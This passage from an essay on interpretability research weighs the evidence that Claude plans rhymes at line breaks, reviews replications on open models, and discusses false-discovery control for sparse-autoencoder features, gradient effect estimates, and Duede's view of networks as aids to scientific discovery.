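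The graph describes the approximate copy, so the team tested its implications on Claude itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, one token at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. They also examined the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted comparisons, and when the team suppressed those features, the model wrote a different sort of line that led up to "habit".

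Injecting "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems made the model end its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. Some of these lines lead naturally to the new ending, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One example printed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature stands for the animal as well as the word.

### What surprise is worth

The team expected improvisation, so they are unlikely to have read a plan into the newline features in the way that someone looking for anger might label an ambiguous direction "anger". They didn't register a prediction, so we have only their later account of what they expected. But they didn't claim to have predicted planning, even though that would have been the more exciting claim.

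The tool is just as flexible when its findings are surprising. With 30 million features, some will relate to rabbits, and a graph traced back from "rabbit" will favour features connected with that word. Partly random SAEs have also come close to trained ones on several measures. Choosing which cases to report adds more flexibility. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. They acknowledge that the published cases are a biased sample.

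Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, complained that interpretability papers often show only their best examples, and asked researchers to test methods on randomly chosen tasks. The 25 poems partly address this concern. But the injection test measures how often Claude follows a plan that someone else has inserted, which could be much more often than it makes a plan of its own.

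A surprising result also needs stronger evidence than an expected one. Suppose researchers test 100 claims they find likely, of which 50 are true, and 100 that would surprise them, of which 10 are true. If the test passes 80 percent of true claims and 5 percent of false ones, about 94 percent of the likely claims that pass will be true (40 out of 42.5), but only 64 percent of the surprising ones (8 out of 12.5).

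The interventions are therefore much better evidence for planning than the surprise. The team labelled and grouped the features before measuring the interventions' effects, so they couldn't have adjusted the labels to fit the results. A poem about moonlight will hardly ever end in "rabbit" by chance, and if the model were improvising, there would be no reason to expect the swap to work only at the newline.

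### Looking for the plan in other models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic has released neither the model's weights nor the transcoder. Several groups have tried it on open models instead, and their results depend partly on what they count as planning.

Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) sets two conditions for planning. The model must have a representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation must shape the words leading up to it. Being able to predict the later word from the activations isn't enough. When a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, its later numbers are easy to predict, but it doesn't need a plan to produce them. Ameisen was also a core contributor to the Claude study.

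Researchers found simple planning in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the models with at least 14 billion weights did this reliably, and turning off their "accountant" features made "an" less likely. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom wrote the rest of the line to lead up to it.

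Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler tool. They subtracted the average activation at the end of lines that rhyme with "sick" from the average for lines that rhyme with "pain", and added the difference at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect in only two of them, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

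Changing the rhyme by intervening at the first line's last word is weak evidence for a plan by itself. An improvising model would also look back at that word to find its rhyme, so altering the model's record of how the word sounds would change its rhyme too. Maar and colleagues have better evidence from the middle of the second line. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the ending, for example to see whether it would still choose "trick" after "And stood for years, enduring every". The models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the words before the ending already favored that rhyme. Lines written under steering favored the new rhyme in the same way.

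Probing gives similar evidence about the newline. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets and found that they predicted the coming rhyme better from the newline than from later positions. Among the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, however, this difference was clear only in the largest of each family. The probe results also don't establish whether the model uses the information at the newline.

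The most thorough attempt to repeat the newline experiment found no effect at the newline. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) used four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights and publicly available transcoders. The prompts stopped just before the rhyming word, and Jacopin tried the swap at every token for 444 combinations of prompt and new rhyme. The swap had a detectable effect in 247 combinations, always at the last token, where the model was about to write the rhyme.

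Random features, used as controls, also had their greatest effect at the last token, so the location mostly reflects where it is easiest to influence the next word. But the rhyme features had a much larger effect. In the two models where the swap worked well, it raised the new word's probability to 0.48 and 0.85, while no random feature raised its own favoured word above 0.003.

Jacopin then let the models write a whole line after an injection at the newline. In 703 of 720 samples from the strongest version of this test, the injected word appeared as the first word of the line, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. These features may have been the wrong ones, because Jacopin had selected them for the words they directly promote, whereas Anthropic's team had traced theirs back from a finished line. So Jacopin also ran a test without features, replacing all activations at the newline with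 those from a matching poem that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced.

Jacopin calls this a boundary condition rather than a refutation, which seems right. The failures are in small models, and the two models that Maar and colleagues could steer well from the newline are much larger. That success is particularly useful because it didn't depend on a transcoder. The original finding about Claude looks sound, but the claim that language models in general plan their rhymes at the newline would be too broad.

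### Ten thousand chances to be wrong

Chance findings are a much bigger problem in searches like the one for popular headlines, which screen thousands of units automatically, than in the poetry work, where the team studied a few features closely.

Suppose the angry-user researcher trains an SAE with 10,000 units on the chatbot's activations and tests whether each unit is linked to the customer later cancelling an order. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 500 units will pass even if none has a real link. This is Mayo's problem of hunting, on a larger scale. The researcher could easily pick ten units whose labels make sense and write a convincing paper about them.

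Some real links would help, but less than one might expect. If the test detects 80 percent of them, the results would be roughly as follows:

| Units with a real link | True hits | False hits | Share of hits that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 100% |
| 200 | 160 | 490 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 36% |

The strictest common remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.000005. The researcher would then rarely report even one false link, but would miss many real ones. In an exploratory search, it often makes more sense to control the false discovery rate, the average share of reported findings that are false.

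The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest. To keep the rate at 10 percent, the researcher finds the last place k in the ranking where the p-value is at most 0.1 × k / 10,000, and reports every unit up to that place. If k is 200, the cutoff is 0.002. About 20 of 10,000 unrelated units would pass that cutoff by chance, which is a tenth of the 200 reported. The standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain ways, and SAE units often overlap in complicated ways that may not satisfy this assumption.

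Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried a method designed for overlapping variables. It gives each unit a knockoff, an artificial double generated without looking at the labels. The doubles are meant to have the same correlations with one another, and with the other units, as the originals have. One classifier then learns to predict the labels from the originals and doubles together, and each unit j gets the score

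W_j = |weight of unit j| − |weight of its double|

If a unit adds nothing to what the other units reveal about the label, the classifier has no reason to prefer it to its double, and W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of units with scores below −t is therefore a rough estimate of how many useless units have scores above t. The researcher chooses the lowest t for which

(1 + number of units with W ≤ −t) / (number of units with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

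Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The SAE had 32,768 units, too many for the method, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active. Of these, 129 passed, with t at 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 units scored below −0.158.

The method is sound in principle, but the results support less than the paper claims. Enkhbayar made the doubles by assuming that the units' activity follows a bell curve. One of the three highest-scoring units was inactive on about 95 percent of the sentences, which is far from a bell curve, so the 10 percent guarantee is only approximate. The guarantee also applies to the average over many repetitions, so more than 13 of these 129 units could be false.

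The paper also concludes that the other three quarters of the units are noise or spurious correlations. That doesn't follow, because a unit can also fail when its link with sentiment is weak, or when another unit carries the same information and is credited instead.

### From a link to an effect

Even from a perfect list of links, the researcher couldn't tell what happens when someone changes a unit. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved that the scores used to find features don't, in general, determine the effects of intervening on those features.

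Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the second is zero for every prompt in the data. The model's output might equal the first number, or the first number plus five times the second. The data would be identical in both cases, so no statistic calculated from it could distinguish them, however many prompts it included. But raising the second number by 1 would leave the output unchanged in the first case and raise it by 5 in the second. In the data that Guo and colleagues used, nearly all of a typical steering change lay in directions along which the prompts didn't vary.

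Their alternative uses the network's gradient. If H is the activation, Δ(H) the planned change and F the output, the estimated effect is

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

This method multiplies the change in each number by the output's sensitivity to that number, adds up the results, and averages the total over prompts. They tested it on four combinations of model and SAE by removing single units and comparing the actual effects with the estimates. Gradients correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97 percent of cases where it changed, while linear probes were right in 17 to 35 percent. The probes did worse than guessing, probably in part because they read only the last token and so predicted no change for units that were active elsewhere.

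In one case, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the search's top-ranked unit hardly changed that probability, but removing the 23rd-ranked unit raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, so it is only an illustration.

False discovery control and gradients therefore solve different problems. The researcher with 10,000 units could use Benjamini–Hochberg or knockoffs to decide which units are really linked to cancellations, but would still need gradients, preferably followed by interventions, to find out which ones affect the chatbot's replies.

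### Proteins and chess

Researchers sometimes study a network only as a means of learning about the world. Hu and colleagues cite Simon and Zou (2025), who trained SAEs on the protein model ESM-2. Some SAE units responded to known parts of proteins. When such a unit was also active on a protein whose database entry didn't list that part, the entry might be incomplete.

Biologists can check a suggestion like this in another database or in the laboratory. If they confirm it, the success is use-novel, because the missing entry can't have helped anyone label the unit. The confirmation would be weaker if the other database's entries came from comparing similar sequences, because ESM-2 learned from sequences too and both could be wrong in the same way.

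Schut and others looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They chose positions that illustrated ideas that seemed to be missing from human play, and showed four top grandmasters these positions along with AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards, the grandmasters did better on other positions of the same kind.

The check here is whether people can use the concept without the network, which is demanding because a meaningless direction in AlphaZero's activations shouldn't help anyone play chess. But players might also improve because they get used to AlphaZero's style. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could show a second group of grandmasters AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, then give both groups the same test. If the test counts AlphaZero's move as the right answer, a better score shows that the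 players learned to agree with AlphaZero, and the reason to think its moves are good is that it wins.

### Duede on discovery and justification

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that scientists can learn from a network that nobody understands. Duede relies on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they establish whether they are true. If a network's output is itself the claim, as in a medical diagnosis, it matters a great deal that nobody can inspect the reasoning. If the output only suggests where to look, scientists can justify the resulting claim by other means.

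Duede's clearest example is about knots. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was related to its signature, a whole number that comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right 78 percent of the time, where chance would give about 25 percent. Gradients showed that three measurements mattered most. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They then constructed knots that broke their first guess, revised it, and proved that for every hyperbolic knot K

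|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

where σ is the signature, vol and inj are two further geometric measurements, and c is a constant. The theorem would be just as true if the gradients had been misleading and the mathematicians had found the formula by luck. Duede adds that they could have found the three important measurements by trying different combinations of inputs, so the interpretability method only saved time.

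The other example is about aftershocks, whose locations a network predicted with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. Researchers found that three known physical quantities accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's forecasts. Duede thinks the improved theory can be justified without relying on the network, because it fits the physics and predicts better than the old one.

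The aftershock case is less secure than the theorem, because a proof is valid however it was found, while a theory's fit to data is weaker evidence if the same data helped shape the theory. If the researchers used certain earthquakes to choose the three quantities, success on those earthquakes is partly accommodation, and they need later earthquakes to test the theory. Duede is right that nobody has to understand the network, but it still matters which data the researchers used to develop the theory.

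Duede's argument applies well to headlines, proteins and chess. If protest headlines do well in a new sample, it doesn't matter whether the SAE unit that suggested the idea was any good. The argument doesn't apply in the same way to the "rabbit" features, because that claim is about the network, and no protein database or proof can settle it. The justification can still come from outside the *tool*, as it did when Maar and colleagues changed rhymes at the newline in two Gemma models using only a difference between averages.
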